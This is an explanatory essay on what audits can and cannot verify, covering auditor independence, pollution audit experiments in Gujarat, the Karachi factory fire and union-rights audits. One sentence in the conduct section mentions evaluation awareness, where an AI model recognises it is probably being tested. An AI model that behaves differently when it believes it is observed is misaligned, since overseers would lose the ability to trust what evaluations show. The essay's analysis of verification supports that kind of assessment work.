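# What audits can verify about independence, neutrality and genuine values

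## What an audit can test: structure, conduct, perception and inner states

In an audit, someone other than the party examined checks evidence against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The most familiar kind is the financial audit, in which accountants check a company's accounts for its shareholders. Governments had audits long before limited companies existed. The English Exchequer had a well-developed one by the late 1170s, according to *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007). Auditors now also inspect factories, hospitals, universities, aid agencies and the developers of artificial intelligence.

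People who commission audits often want to know whether an accountant is independent, whether an aid agency is neutral, or whether a company or an AI model really holds the values it states. No document shows any of this directly, so an auditor has to infer it from what can be inspected. How much the auditor can infer depends on the kind of property.

### Criterion, evidence, conclusion

In every audit, the auditor judges evidence against a stated requirement, called a criterion. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists laws, published standards and an organisation's own policies among the possible criteria. The choice of criterion matters because an organisation can comply fully with a weak policy of its own.

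The European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) glossary entry *Audit evidence* reproduces ISO's definition of the term as records, statements of fact or other information that are relevant to the criterion and verifiable. ISO's fuller definition of an audit, in ERA's *Audit*, adds that auditors must not be responsible for what they audit. This allows internal audits, which an organisation runs on itself, but an outsider deciding whether to trust the organisation will usually want an external one.

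Millbrook Pantry is an invented charity founded by members of one church. It delivers about 3,000 food parcels a year in a town with two religious communities and promises to serve both alike. A foundation considering funding it hires an auditor.

She cannot follow 3,000 parcels, so she draws 60 at random from the delivery log and phones the households. Suppose all 60 confirm that the parcel came. If 5% of the year's deliveries had gone wrong, a random sample of 60 would miss every bad one a little under 5% of the time, so a failure rate that high is hard to believe. But if only 1% had gone wrong, the sample would miss every bad one more often than not. No sample from the log, however large, can reveal a household that the charity refused, because the log records only deliveries. To find refusals, she needs a list that the charity did not write, such as referrals from local doctors.

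She uses the checked information to make findings about which requirements were met, then draws an overall conclusion and writes a report. The report carries a level of assurance, which is how much confidence the conclusion is meant to give readers. For financial statements, IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* sets the aim at "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute. IDI's *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025), written for public-sector auditors, says that reaching this level requires enough evidence of the right kind to reduce audit risk to an acceptably low level. Audit risk is, roughly, the chance of approving accounts that contain a serious error. Some of that risk remains, so even a well-conducted audit can reach a wrong conclusion.

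### Four things a criterion can refer to

The foundation could ask the auditor about four quite different sorts of thing at Millbrook Pantry.

One is a structural fact, a recorded feature of an organisation such as its ownership, funding, policies or reporting lines. "No more than a third of the trustees belong to the founding church" is a criterion of this sort. The auditor reads the trust deed, the register of trustees and the bank statements, and compares them with whatever outsiders hold, such as the charity regulator's file. Forgery and omission are the main dangers, and outside records catch a lot of both. The effect of the structure stays open, though. Trustees with no tie to the church may still defer to the founder at every vote. (Accountants have this trouble with their own profession, and so distinguish independence of mind, an auditor's actual freedom from compromising influences,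 from independence in appearance, how the auditor looks to a reasonable, informed outsider.)

Conduct is what a person, organisation or AI model is observed or recorded doing. Here the criterion might be that every referred household gets a parcel within two days, whichever community it belongs to. The auditor can match the doctors' referrals against the log, ring the households and ride along in the van. Conduct is hard to fake on a large scale because people outside the charity have their own evidence of it. However, people may behave differently when observed. A driver accompanied by an auditor will take more care to knock twice and wait. AI researchers face a similar problem, called evaluation awareness, when a model recognises that it is probably being tested.

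The foundation may care just as much about perception, which is what a named group believes about the charity. A survey is the right way to measure it. Suppose 400 randomly chosen adults respond, and 81% of them, give or take four points, believe that Millbrook Pantry treats both communities alike. That is a solid result about the town, but it could hide a split between the communities. If 300 of the respondents come from the founders' community and 92% of them believe it, while only 48% of the other 100 do, the overall figure is still 81%. The criterion therefore needs to name the group whose beliefs are being measured.

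Inner states are motives, beliefs, aims or values that people infer from other evidence and do not observe directly. To find out whether the director runs the pantry to feed people or to win converts, the auditor can interview her, read her emails and talk to former staff. Most of what the auditor finds will fit either answer, because a director who wanted converts would also deliver parcels on time. The useful evidence comes from occasions when the two aims would lead her to act differently. If she once turned down a large gift because the donor wanted a prayer card in every box, that is some evidence that she aims to feed people, though she may only have feared bad press. If the criterion concerns the values of "the charity", somebody must first decide whose values are in question, because the director, trustees, drivers and volunteers may want different things.

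### Measuring is not verifying

Measuring something means putting a number on it by a repeatable procedure, while verifying a claim means establishing that it is true. People easily mistake measurement for verification because a number with a margin of error looks like an established fact.

The Millbrook survey verifies that about 81% of adults believe the pantry is even-handed, but not that it is. The sceptical half of the smaller community may be repeating a rumour, or the contented majority may never have needed a parcel. Surveying 4,000 people would shrink the margin of error but still not show whether the pantry is even-handed. Many other facts can be verified without measurement, such as whether the treasurer is the director's brother.

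An auditor cannot observe inner states such as motives, but evidence can support claims about them, sometimes strongly, as when criminal courts find intent. ISO's definition requires the *evidence* to be verifiable. When the director says that she wants to serve everyone, the auditor can verify that she said it, when, and to whom. Any conclusion about what she wants is an inference from that evidence and needs its own justification.

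### Proxies

Auditors often can't measure the property they are interested in, so they measure a proxy instead. At Millbrook Pantry, the number of complaints per year might serve as a proxy for fair treatment. As long as nobody has a reason to influence the count, it will probably be higher in years when drivers treat people badly.

Suppose the foundation now announces that it will renew the grant only if complaints stay below ten. The manager can meet that target by improving the service. She can also move the complaints form to the back of the website, or have volunteers settle grievances at the door so that nobody records them. Hiding complaints is usually easier. The count falls either way, so someone who sees only the count can no longer tell whether the service is good or complaints are being hidden. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure becomes less useful once people aim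 at it.

Besides producing a bad number, an audit can harm the work and motives of the people it assesses. *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026) describes how measures of efficiency and productivity pulled the two scholars away from the teaching, research and pastoral care that they thought important. Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, cites behavioural studies in which heavy control "crowds out" good motives until people start acting out of self-interest. If that happens at Millbrook, the audit will have weakened the commitment that the foundation hoped to confirm.

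### Made auditable

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, built an account of modern institutions around problems like these in *The Audit Society* (1997). He started with the spread of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, when medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits joined the financial kind. According to LSE's summary, he attributes this spread to governments moving from direct control to relying on regulatory bodies and on organisations' control of themselves, which somebody then had to check.

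An auditor cannot sit in on every lesson or operation, but she can check a system of records, so organisations build one for her. Power describes them as being "made auditable" when they set up reporting lines, controls and paper trails for outsiders to inspect. Shore and Wright saw this in British schools, universities and charities, which all began producing records and minutes to prepare for outside inspectors. Auditors therefore inspect the organisation's own system for monitoring itself, "rather than the real time practices of the auditee", as Power wrote in a 1994 essay that Maltby quotes.

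Such an exercise is called a mechanism review. It checks whether policies and procedures exist and operate, not whether they achieve their purpose. At Millbrook the auditor would confirm that the equal-treatment policy exists, that all volunteers have signed it, that staff log each complaint, and that the trustees discuss the log every quarter. The charity could pass every check while its drivers skipped one street. The public tends to expect more from an audit than auditors deliver, and Power argued that this gap suits both auditors, who can charge for the higher expectation, and regulators, who can point to an audit as a sign that they are in control.

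Maltby's paper is the sharpest reply to Power. She objects that he declined to define audit, which let him treat a hospital review and a company's accounts as one phenomenon. She also objects that he offered little evidence, and cites a 2004 study of public management in eight countries, by Christopher Hood and colleagues, which found that the role of audit had declined. Hood's team called Power's thesis a textbook case of "selection on the dependent variable", or picking cases because they already show the result. Maltby adds that Power left out the people who want audits to work, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses if an auditor had warned them in time. Some audits do work. In 1997 the accounting firm Ernst & Young reported lethal dangers to workers making Nike's shoes in Vietnam, in an audit of the kind that companies commission and pay for. Maltby also points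 out that British product standards help to identify electrical goods that could electrocute people.

Power has conceded much of the point about evidence. He wrote in *The audit society - second thoughts* (2000) that many of his claims needed more empirical support, and in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024) he addressed the charges of a British bias and of sampling on the dependent variable. He has also softened his claims about harm. His 2019 article accepts that record-keeping can make a value visible inside an organisation when it otherwise wouldn't be. This is close to the more positive role for auditing that Humphrey and Owen had considered in *Debating the 'Power' of Audit* (2000). At Millbrook, for example, once the log shows deliveries by community, a trustee may notice a gap that nobody had intended.

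Maltby seems right about how far the audit society has spread, and she is right that audits can find real dangers. Her argument is weaker against the narrower claim about systems, because her best examples involve inspecting the thing itself, such as a factory or an appliance. A dangerous appliance fails a safety test whatever the state of the manufacturer's paperwork. The remaining question for any particular audit is whether a bad performer would have failed it. Her closing charge, that the complaints about audit amount to "a stifled chorus of fury at being made accountable", is a claim about an inner state, and she offers little evidence for it.

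### How much a pass is worth

Suppose the foundation puts the chance that Millbrook Pantry treats both communities alike at 70% before any audit, and that a charity that does so passes 95% of the time. To work out how likely equal treatment is after a pass, the foundation also needs to know how often a charity that favours one community would pass.

Picture 1,000 charities in Millbrook's position. Of the 700 that treat people alike, 665 pass. The results for the other 300 depend on the audit:

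| Share of unfair charities that pass | Unfair charities passing | All passes | Probability of fair treatment after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 680 | about 98% |
| 60% | 180 | 845 | about 79% |
| 95% | 285 | 950 | 70% |

In the bottom row, the foundation learns nothing from the audit it paid for. If *p* is the prior probability that a party has the property, *s* is the pass rate among parties that have it and *f* is the pass rate among those that lack it, then by Bayes' theorem the probability after a pass is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *f* equals *s*, this reduces to *p*. A pass is informative only to the extent that parties lacking the property are more likely to fail than parties that have it.

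The figures are invented, but we can guess which methods belong in which row. Checking the doctors' referrals against what households report might belong near the top. Reviewing policies and minutes that the charity prepared for the audit probably belongs in the middle, and a signed statement of values at the bottom, since anyone can sign one. In the middle row, a fail is more informative than a pass. Only 35 of the 155 charities that fail are fair, so a fail lowers the probability that a charity is fair from 70% to about 23%.

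Repeating the audit helps only modestly. In the middle row, a second pass would raise the probability from 79% to about 85% if the second audit were a fresh test. If the charity passed both times because of the same tidy binder, the probability stays close to 79%.

The hardest number to estimate is *f*, because it requires a set of organisations known to lack the property and a count of how many passed the audit anyway. Such sets sometimes exist for conduct. For example, a court or newspaper may establish that certain charities were turning people away, and anyone can then look up their old audit reports. A director's motives can seldom be established this way without a confession.

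## Financial auditors: independence of mind and independence in appearance

In a financial audit, the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor and can hire a different one the next year, so an auditor who wants to keep the client has a reason to go easy on it. Whether this reason sways a particular auditor is a matter of that auditor's state of mind.

Accountants distinguish independence of mind, also called independence in fact, from independence in appearance. Investors ultimately want independence of mind, but a regulator can more easily assess independence in appearance, from contracts, shareholdings and fees. *Perceptions of Auditor Independence* (Beattie, Brandt and Fearnley, 1999) gives the usual reason for relying on appearance, which is that third parties cannot observe independence in fact directly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates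 the auditors of listed companies, argues that appearance also matters because investors who doubt an auditor's independence will take little comfort from the audit and be far less likely to buy the company's securities.

Large audit firms have disputed the argument from confidence. Around 2000, KPMG objected that appearances alone could not make financial statements more reliable, as Glazer and Jaenicke recount in *A Pathology of the Independence Standards Board's Conceptual Framework Project*. That seems correct, but the SEC had an older argument that doesn't depend on confidence. In a 1950 speech, an SEC official warned that the most dangerous influences on accountants are those they do not recognise in themselves, and called guarding the public against "such unconscious bias" by far the most important purpose of the rules. If accountants cannot detect their own bias, asking them about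 it is little use, so a regulator has to look at the circumstances likely to produce it.

### The American rule and the international code

The SEC's general standard for auditor independence is in Rule 2-01(b) of Regulation S-X, reproduced in the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. The SEC will not recognise an accountant as independent unless the accountant is capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on every issue in the engagement. It will also refuse if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts and circumstances would conclude that the accountant is not capable of this. An auditor who is in fact impartial can therefore fail the standard. The SEC amended other parts of the rule in 2020 but left this standard unchanged, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2021).

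The SEC judges independence in appearance by what a reasonable investor would conclude, meaning one who knows all the relevant facts and weighs them sensibly. This investor is hypothetical, and the SEC does not survey real investors, who know only a fraction of the facts and may have just read an alarming headline. Its judgement therefore rests mostly on structural facts and can differ from what actual investors believe.

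TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) lists four warning signs for judging auditor independence. A service or relationship is suspect if it gives the auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, has auditors check their own work, has them act as the client's management or staff, or makes them the client's advocate.

Paragraph (c) then prohibits outright particular investments, jobs, business ties and services. Each prohibition begins "An accountant is not independent if", as Jay Bornstein, a retired Ernst & Young partner, points out in CFO. Owning one share of a client disqualifies an accountant just as owning 10,000 does. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress also barred audit firms from keeping a client's books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit, among other things. Firms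 may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, approves it beforehand.

Prohibitions like these are easy to verify because each depends on whether a record exists. They can also miss larger threats to independence. Bornstein describes a company whose audit firm had stopped running the payroll for two employees of a small, remote subsidiary. He compares this with a partner whose only account pays $50 million a year for its audit. Only the payroll work breaks the rule, but the $50 million account gives the partner a far stronger reason to please the client.

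The code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), which many other countries follow or adapt, also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. It contains some prohibitions, but it generally requires accountants to identify threats to independence, such as self-interest or familiarity with the client, and then remove them or use safeguards to reduce them to an acceptable level.

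The Independence Standards Board, which the SEC and the accounting profession had set up in 1997, tried to bring this threats-and-safeguards method to the United States. Glazer and Jaenicke directed its project to draft the principles. The SEC rejected the method in November 2000 because it would depend on firms assessing their own self-interest. The SEC's chief accountant later repeated the phrase "fox guarding the henhouse". The board's executive director replied that standard-setters, not audit firms, would do the analysis and could still ban whatever they found too dangerous. The board closed soon afterwards without adopting its framework. The method is also harder to audit. An inspector can confirm that a firm wrote down the threats and chose a safeguard, which is a mechanism review, but has to redo the firm's judgement to know whether the safeguard was enough.

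### DeAngelo's definition

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo proposed a definition that avoids minds altogether. Suppose a company's accounts contain a breach, such as an inflated sales figure. The auditor has to discover it and then report it. DeAngelo defined the auditor's independence from that client as the conditional probability of reporting a breach, given that the auditor has discovered it. The chance that a breach gets reported is then

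P(reported) = P(discovered) × P(reported | discovered)

where the first factor depends on skill and effort and the second is independence. An auditor who discovers 80% of breaches and reports 90% of those will report 72% of all breaches.

The definition treats independence as a matter of conduct, measured by the share of discovered breaches that the auditor reports. Calculating that share requires a full list of the auditor's discoveries, which only the auditor has. An outsider who learns years later which breaches existed can at best estimate the 72% that were both discovered and reported, and an auditor who discovered 90% of breaches and reported 80% of those would produce the same figure.

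The energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001 after its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts without reservation. Critics accused Andersen of going along with Enron to protect its audit and consulting fees. Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2004) note in *Independence in Appearance and in Fact* that outsiders could not have observed at the time whether Andersen's auditors were independent in fact. After Enron collapsed, people inferred that they weren't. But the collapse alone doesn't show this, because independent auditors could also have missed the problems.

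Kizirian and Sargsyan (2016), in *The Effect Of Non-Audit Services On Independent Auditor Judgment*, object that DeAngelo's definition is too narrow, because a wish to please the client can also affect how hard an auditor looks for breaches. Under that definition, an auditor who plans a light audit, discovers one small breach and reports it scores 100%.

### Consulting fees

Most of the evidence concerns non-audit services, such as tax advice, systems design and other consulting, that audit firms sell to companies they also audit. In November 2000 the SEC ordered companies to disclose what they paid for these services, which let researchers compare the fees with the quality of each company's accounts. If the fees compromise auditors, companies that pay higher fees should have worse accounts.

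In 2002 Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies whose auditors earned a larger share of their fees from consulting made larger discretionary accruals, which are accounting adjustments that leave managers some latitude. These companies also more often just met or beat analysts' profit forecasts. Kizirian and Sargsyan cite four later studies that used different designs and concluded that the result did not carry over to other measures, or from large clients to small ones.

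DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam looked more directly at auditors' conduct by checking whether the auditors of struggling companies warned that those companies might not survive. They found no association between these warnings and consulting fees. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz studied restatements, in which a company later corrects its accounts, and found fewer where the auditor had earned more from tax work. Their one worrying result concerned a catch-all category of unspecified services.

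Kizirian and Sargsyan used data from the working papers of 78 audits that one office of a large firm carried out between 1996 and 1999. In 41 of these, the client also bought non-audit services from the firm, at an average fee of about $241,000. Auditors rated the risk of error lower when their own firm had designed the client's financial information system, but other consulting made no significant difference. Neither kind of consulting affected how large an error the auditors would tolerate. The researchers reason that a better system does lower the risk of error, and conclude that consulting had not biased the auditors. However, auditors reluctant to doubt a colleague's work would produce the same pattern, and 78 audits from one office are a small sample from which to conclude that there is no effect.

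Investors, in contrast, often do react to the fees. *Assessing The Appearance Of Auditor Independence Using Behavioral Research Methodology* (Colbert, Murray and Nieschwietz, 2008) cites one study in which more shareholders voted against keeping an auditor who earned more from consulting, and another in which share prices responded less to the earnings of companies with such auditors. Perhaps the fees damage the appearance of independence but not independence of mind. Or perhaps accruals and restatements are too rough as proxies for an auditor's state of mind to reveal a moderate effect.

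To measure perception more directly, Colbert and colleagues sent an invented loan application to 1,500 American loan officers. The versions differed only in whether the applicant paid its auditor nothing or 30% of the audit fee for systems design, and likewise for tax services. They got 131 replies and used 113. On a scale from 0 to 10, average confidence in the auditor's independence was 7.20 without tax fees and 6.46 with them, a difference that would arise by chance about 8% of the time if tax fees had no effect. Systems fees made no detectable difference. If the loan officers were worried by anything, it was tax services, which Congress still allows and which are associated with fewer restatements, rather than systems design, which Congress had banned. The response rate was under 9% and the result misses the usual 5% threshold, so I wouldn't base a policy on it, but it does illustrate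 how far perception can differ from the other evidence.

Disclosure can even make investors' beliefs less accurate. Dopuch and colleagues had 72 business students, in groups of six, trade shares in laboratory markets over 15 short "days". A computer played the auditor and reported each day's share value with some error. An unbiased auditor's reports were equally likely to be too high or too low, while a biased auditor's reports were never too low. Some groups learned nothing about the auditor's other work. The rest read either that the auditor sold only audits and that people commonly regard such auditors as unbiased, or that it also sold other services and that people commonly regard such auditors as biased.

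By the fourth day at the latest, past errors had given the students conclusive evidence of which version they had. The researchers scored their beliefs from 0 (wrong and very confident) to 1 (right and very confident). The averages after that evidence had arrived were:

| Auditor's reports | No information | Sells no other services | Sells other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.90 | about 1.0 | 0.70 |
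| Biased | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

When the auditor looked independent but was biased, the students did about as well as people guessing. Accurate disclosures did not help significantly compared with no disclosure. The students overpaid for shares when a biased auditor looked independent, but they overpaid by about as much when it looked biased, so mistaken beliefs cannot fully explain the overpayment. Telling people what is "commonly" believed gives them a stronger hint than a fee disclosed in a company filing, but real investors rarely get conclusive evidence within four days.

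### Whether an auditor can be impartial at all

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argue that bias usually enters unconsciously, while the auditor is still interpreting the evidence. They think the usual debate starts from bad psychology because calls for independence assume an auditor who first forms an honest judgement and is then tempted to misreport it. If that were so, ethics training and the threat of punishment might work.

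Their main support comes from experiments based on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants read the same documents, played the plaintiff or the defendant, and predicted what an impartial judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted substantially larger awards than defendants. Neither paying participants for accuracy nor having them write an essay arguing the other side's case made a measurable difference. Participants who were told about the bias expected it in their opponents but not in themselves. The bias shrank a good deal only when participants learned their roles after reading the documents.

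Auditors know their role before they examine the accounts. They also know the managers whom an unfavorable report would hurt, but not the investors whom a false one would hurt, and accounting standards often leave room for a convenient interpretation. The three researchers conclude that impartiality is psychologically impossible "under current institutional arrangements". They mention outside appointment of auditors, compulsory rotation and a ban on consulting as possible reforms.

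If they are right, DeAngelo's measure has a worse problem than missing data. An auditor who sincerely considers a dubious figure acceptable has not "discovered" a breach, so they can report every breach they discover and still favour the client every time.

Bornstein's article in CFO gives a practitioner's answer that relies on four protections: the partner's professionalism, an audit committee that hires the auditor in place of management, inspections by the US audit regulator, and a firm culture in which no client is too big to lose. Professionalism and culture are weak replies to an argument about bias in sincere people. The committee and the inspections are stronger because they change who can reward or punish the auditor. The experiments also support a weaker claim than "impossible". They show an average bias among people playing opponents in a lawsuit, which doesn't establish that every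 auditor misjudges every account. The SEC's 1950 speech is evidence that regulators were considering unconscious bias long before the psychologists raised it.

Young (2006), in *Examining Audit Relations*, argues that regulators should stop using independence as a guide. She considers it unachievable while management pays, hires and fires the auditor, and objects to tying regulation to a state of mind that nobody can observe. She wants regulators to examine the auditor's relationships with the client, the audit committee and the audit firm instead, and ask whether each makes the auditor more or less likely to restrain aggressive accounting. An inspector can check these relationships. But the prohibitions in Rule 2-01(c) already regulate relationships, and her proposal would remove the general standard, which lets the SEC object to unlisted arrangements. Regulators would also need some idea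 of biased judgement to explain why one relationship is worse than another.

### Changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

Fee studies compare companies that chose their own arrangements, so they cannot easily separate the effect of an arrangement from the kind of company that chooses it. An experiment with environmental auditors, rather than accountants, in the Indian state of Gujarat avoided this problem.

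A scheme that Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996 requires highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plant chose and paid the auditor. The rules barred any firm from auditing a plant for more than three years running and let the board strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, infer that auditors often skipped measurements.

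Working with the board, they randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions to a new system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Who checked the auditor | The board, with little scrutiny | Engineering colleges, which remeasured a random 20% of readings unannounced |
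| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of plants under the usual system, without warning the plants' auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that false reporting by about 80%.

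From these results we can estimate the pass rate among parties that lack the property, which is usually unknown. Under the usual system, about 56% of readings were truly within the limit and auditors passed about 84%. If they passed every reading within the limit, they also passed about 65% of those over it, so a pass raised the probability that a reading was within the limit only from 56% to 66%. On the same assumption, auditors under the new system passed about 14% of readings over the limit, and a pass raised the probability from about 62% to 92%. These estimates assume the colleges' measurements were correct, although the colleges typically measured some days after the auditors.

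The result does not seem to come from honest firms choosing the new system. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems, those under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show a reading within the limit. A stricter comparison, using the gap between each firm's readings and the colleges', found a difference in the same direction but was less precise.

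Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants cut back. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for plants far over the limit, so plants only slightly over it had less to fear from an honest report. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, the board later adopted random assignment, fixed fees and academic rechecks for its own scheme and put them into effect in January 2015.

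The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but they had not randomised its timing. The experiment lasted only two years, and they acknowledge that the colleges might eventually have colluded with auditors.

The experiment is strong evidence that the structure of an audit affects what auditors report, but much weaker evidence about their state of mind. Duflo and colleagues present it partly as a test of whether the ties that Bazerman and colleagues describe can withstand a change in incentives, and reporting improved sharply once the incentives changed. That fits the psychologists' claim, which they limited to "current institutional arrangements", since outside appointment was among the reforms they had mentioned. But an auditor who invents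 a reading without taking a sample knows that it is invented, while valuing a doubtful debt leaves far more room for self-deception. Chimney readings can't show whether random assignment would prevent that self-deception.

Accurate reports also don't show why the auditors became accurate. They may have welcomed the chance to do the job properly, wanted the bonus, or feared the rechecks. One tentative result suggests fear was a factor. Audit firms that had just had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the usual system, where they had previously had no reason to expect a recheck.

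## Factory audits: visible conditions and workers' rights

On 20 August 2012, the Italian company RINA certified that Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, met SA8000, an international standard for working conditions. On 11 September, a fire at the factory killed more than 250 workers. *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, by Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group that campaigned for the victims, cites different reports of 259 and 262 deaths. The exact number is uncertain because the fire left many bodies unrecognisable and most Pakistani workers have no formal contract.

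RINA never visited the factory. It subcontracted the inspection to RI&CA, which carried out audits in June and July. Two inspectors found that the factory met the standard in nine areas, including health and safety, child labour and minimum wages, according to the press report *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). The body that accredits SA8000 certifiers had not accredited RI&CA, which was known for approving an unusually high share of Pakistani factories.

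A federal investigation found no fire alarms, two permanently locked exits on the second floor and grids over the windows. It also found an illegally built wooden mezzanine, which burned quickly and blocked the stairs. An inspector could have seen all of these conditions. Investigators later gave the Sindh High Court a suspect's claim that a political party official had demanded 200 million rupees from the owners that August, which points to arson as the cause of the fire but does not explain why the exits were locked.

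RINA replied that the factory had complied when the inspectors visited and that conditions had changed by the time of the fire. A customer of the factory, apparently the German retailer KiK, said in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi* that an independent firm had audited it four times, until "no fire safety findings were left". Some of this may be true. A man who had worked there for five years told Clean Clothes Campaign that the factory put up fire extinguishers only on the days auditors came, and owners can also unlock doors for an inspection. But RINA's explanation is hard to believe for the window grids and the mezzanine, unless the owners added them in the two months before the fire.

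The certificate may also have done harm. An article in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) argues that it left the owners and KiK with no incentive to make the building safer. The workers would have been better off without the audit if a worried buyer would otherwise have sent a fire engineer.

### How a factory audit works

In a social audit, an auditor checks whether a factory follows the code of conduct that a brand sets for its suppliers, which covers matters such as pay, hours and safety. If the audit is announced, managers have several weeks' notice in which to fix problems or hide them.

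The auditor tours the site with a checklist. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) describes the one used by a leading auditing firm, on which the auditor marks each item as a violation or not. Seven items concern emergencies, such as blocked exits or missing emergency lighting, and others cover fire safety, toilets and the work floor. Factories can stage conditions for the tour by putting out extinguishers and keeping children at home that day, although experienced auditors learn to find signs of child labour when no children are present.

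Auditors next check documents such as payrolls, time cards and proof of age. A factory that underpays its workers can keep a second payroll to show visitors, so auditors have to compare records that different people keep for different purposes. For example, a production log with entries for Sunday contradicts a payroll that shows no work that day.

The auditor also interviews workers, who may know about the second payroll but have reason to keep quiet. Survivors of the Karachi fire said they had lied to auditors about their working conditions because they were threatened with dismissal. The auditor then lists the violations, and the factory agrees to a corrective action plan, which a later visit may check. The whole audit often takes a day or two. An industry expert told Human Rights Watch that clients who send one person for one day get correspondingly limited results.

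### Outcome standards and process rights

Despite these weaknesses, codes of conduct have improved some things. *The ETI code of labour practice* (Barrientos and Smith, 2006) studied farms and factories that supplied members of the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and campaign groups. Barrientos and Smith later explained the results by distinguishing outcome standards from process rights. An outcome standard sets a level employers must meet, such as a minimum wage or a number of fire exits. Process rights, such as freedom of association and freedom from discrimination, let workers press for better conditions without specifying what those conditions will be. Freedom of association includes the right to form a union and, in most codes, to bargain collectively.

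The full findings, published by the Ethical Trading Initiative, cover 25 worksites in five countries:

| Change that managers or workers attributed at least partly to a code | Worksites, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Better health and safety | 20 |
| Shorter working hours | 16 |
| Minimum wage encouraged for some workers | 9 |
| Less discrimination | 5 |
| Some help to union activity or freedom of association | 5 |
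| Higher union membership or a new collective agreement | 0 |

The sample was small, and the researchers warn that it may lean towards progressive suppliers, which would make the zero more striking. The divide between visible conditions and workers' rights has exceptions. On three Costa Rican banana farms, supervisors' verbal abuse became rare, although it can't be physically measured. Almost all the workers there also said that the company now told them they were free to join a union. An auditor can easily verify that announcement, but some workers still thought the company would sack them if they joined.

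These figures measure what changed but not which violations auditors noticed. Codes might have done little for unions because auditors missed violations, or because nobody acted on the ones they found.

### How seldom auditors find violations of union rights

Anner (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, found evidence of both problems. He coded all 805 factory audits carried out between 2002 and 2010 by the Fair Labor Association (FLA), an American monitoring body with companies, universities and campaign groups on its board. The auditors recorded 14,401 violations. Of these, 40% concerned health and safety, 31% concerned wages, benefits and hours, and 5%, or a little under one per audit, concerned freedom of association.

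Anner doubts that the factories simply respected unions, because the FLA also investigates complaints from outsiders, and in the 19 cases it took up over the same period, freedom of association made up 32% of the violations. People often complain to the FLA because of a dispute over a union, so we should expect a higher share there. Anner therefore also compared the FLA's average findings for each country with two expert ratings of labour rights. The ratings agreed fairly well with each other (a correlation of 0.63) but only weakly with the FLA's findings (0.16 and 0.31). Both put Guatemala among the worst offenders, while the FLA's auditors found no violations of freedom of association there. The ratings cover whole countries and the FLA visited only a few factories in each, so a perfect match was never likely, but that difference doesn't easily explain why the auditors found no such violations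 in Guatemala.

When auditors did find such violations, factories at least partly corrected only 38.5% of them between 2007 and 2010, by the FLA's own count, compared with an average of 72% in other areas. Auditors most often proposed writing a policy as the remedy. That won't stop a manager who is deliberately breaking a union, though it might help one who didn't know the law.

Violations of workers' rights can be hard to verify, partly because they can depend on the employer's reason for acting. A dismissal letter may read the same whether the manager sacked someone for working slowly or for organising a union. In 2008 the clothing company Russell Athletic announced that it would close a factory in Honduras after talks with its union had stalled. Russell blamed falling demand, while the union blamed the company's hostility towards it. The FLA first sent consultants to the parent company's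 headquarters in Kentucky. They found no document saying that Russell had closed the plant to get rid of the union, though few companies would write one.

An auditing firm then went to Honduras and reported no evidence of hostility "beyond a shadow of doubt". Adrian Goldin, a consultant to the International Labour Organization (ILO), reviewed the audit and found that the firm had given almost no weight to workers' testimony. The auditors had interviewed many workers in groups inside the factory, for a time with a plant manager outside the door. Goldin concluded that the factory had closed, at least to a significant extent, because of the union's existence and activity.

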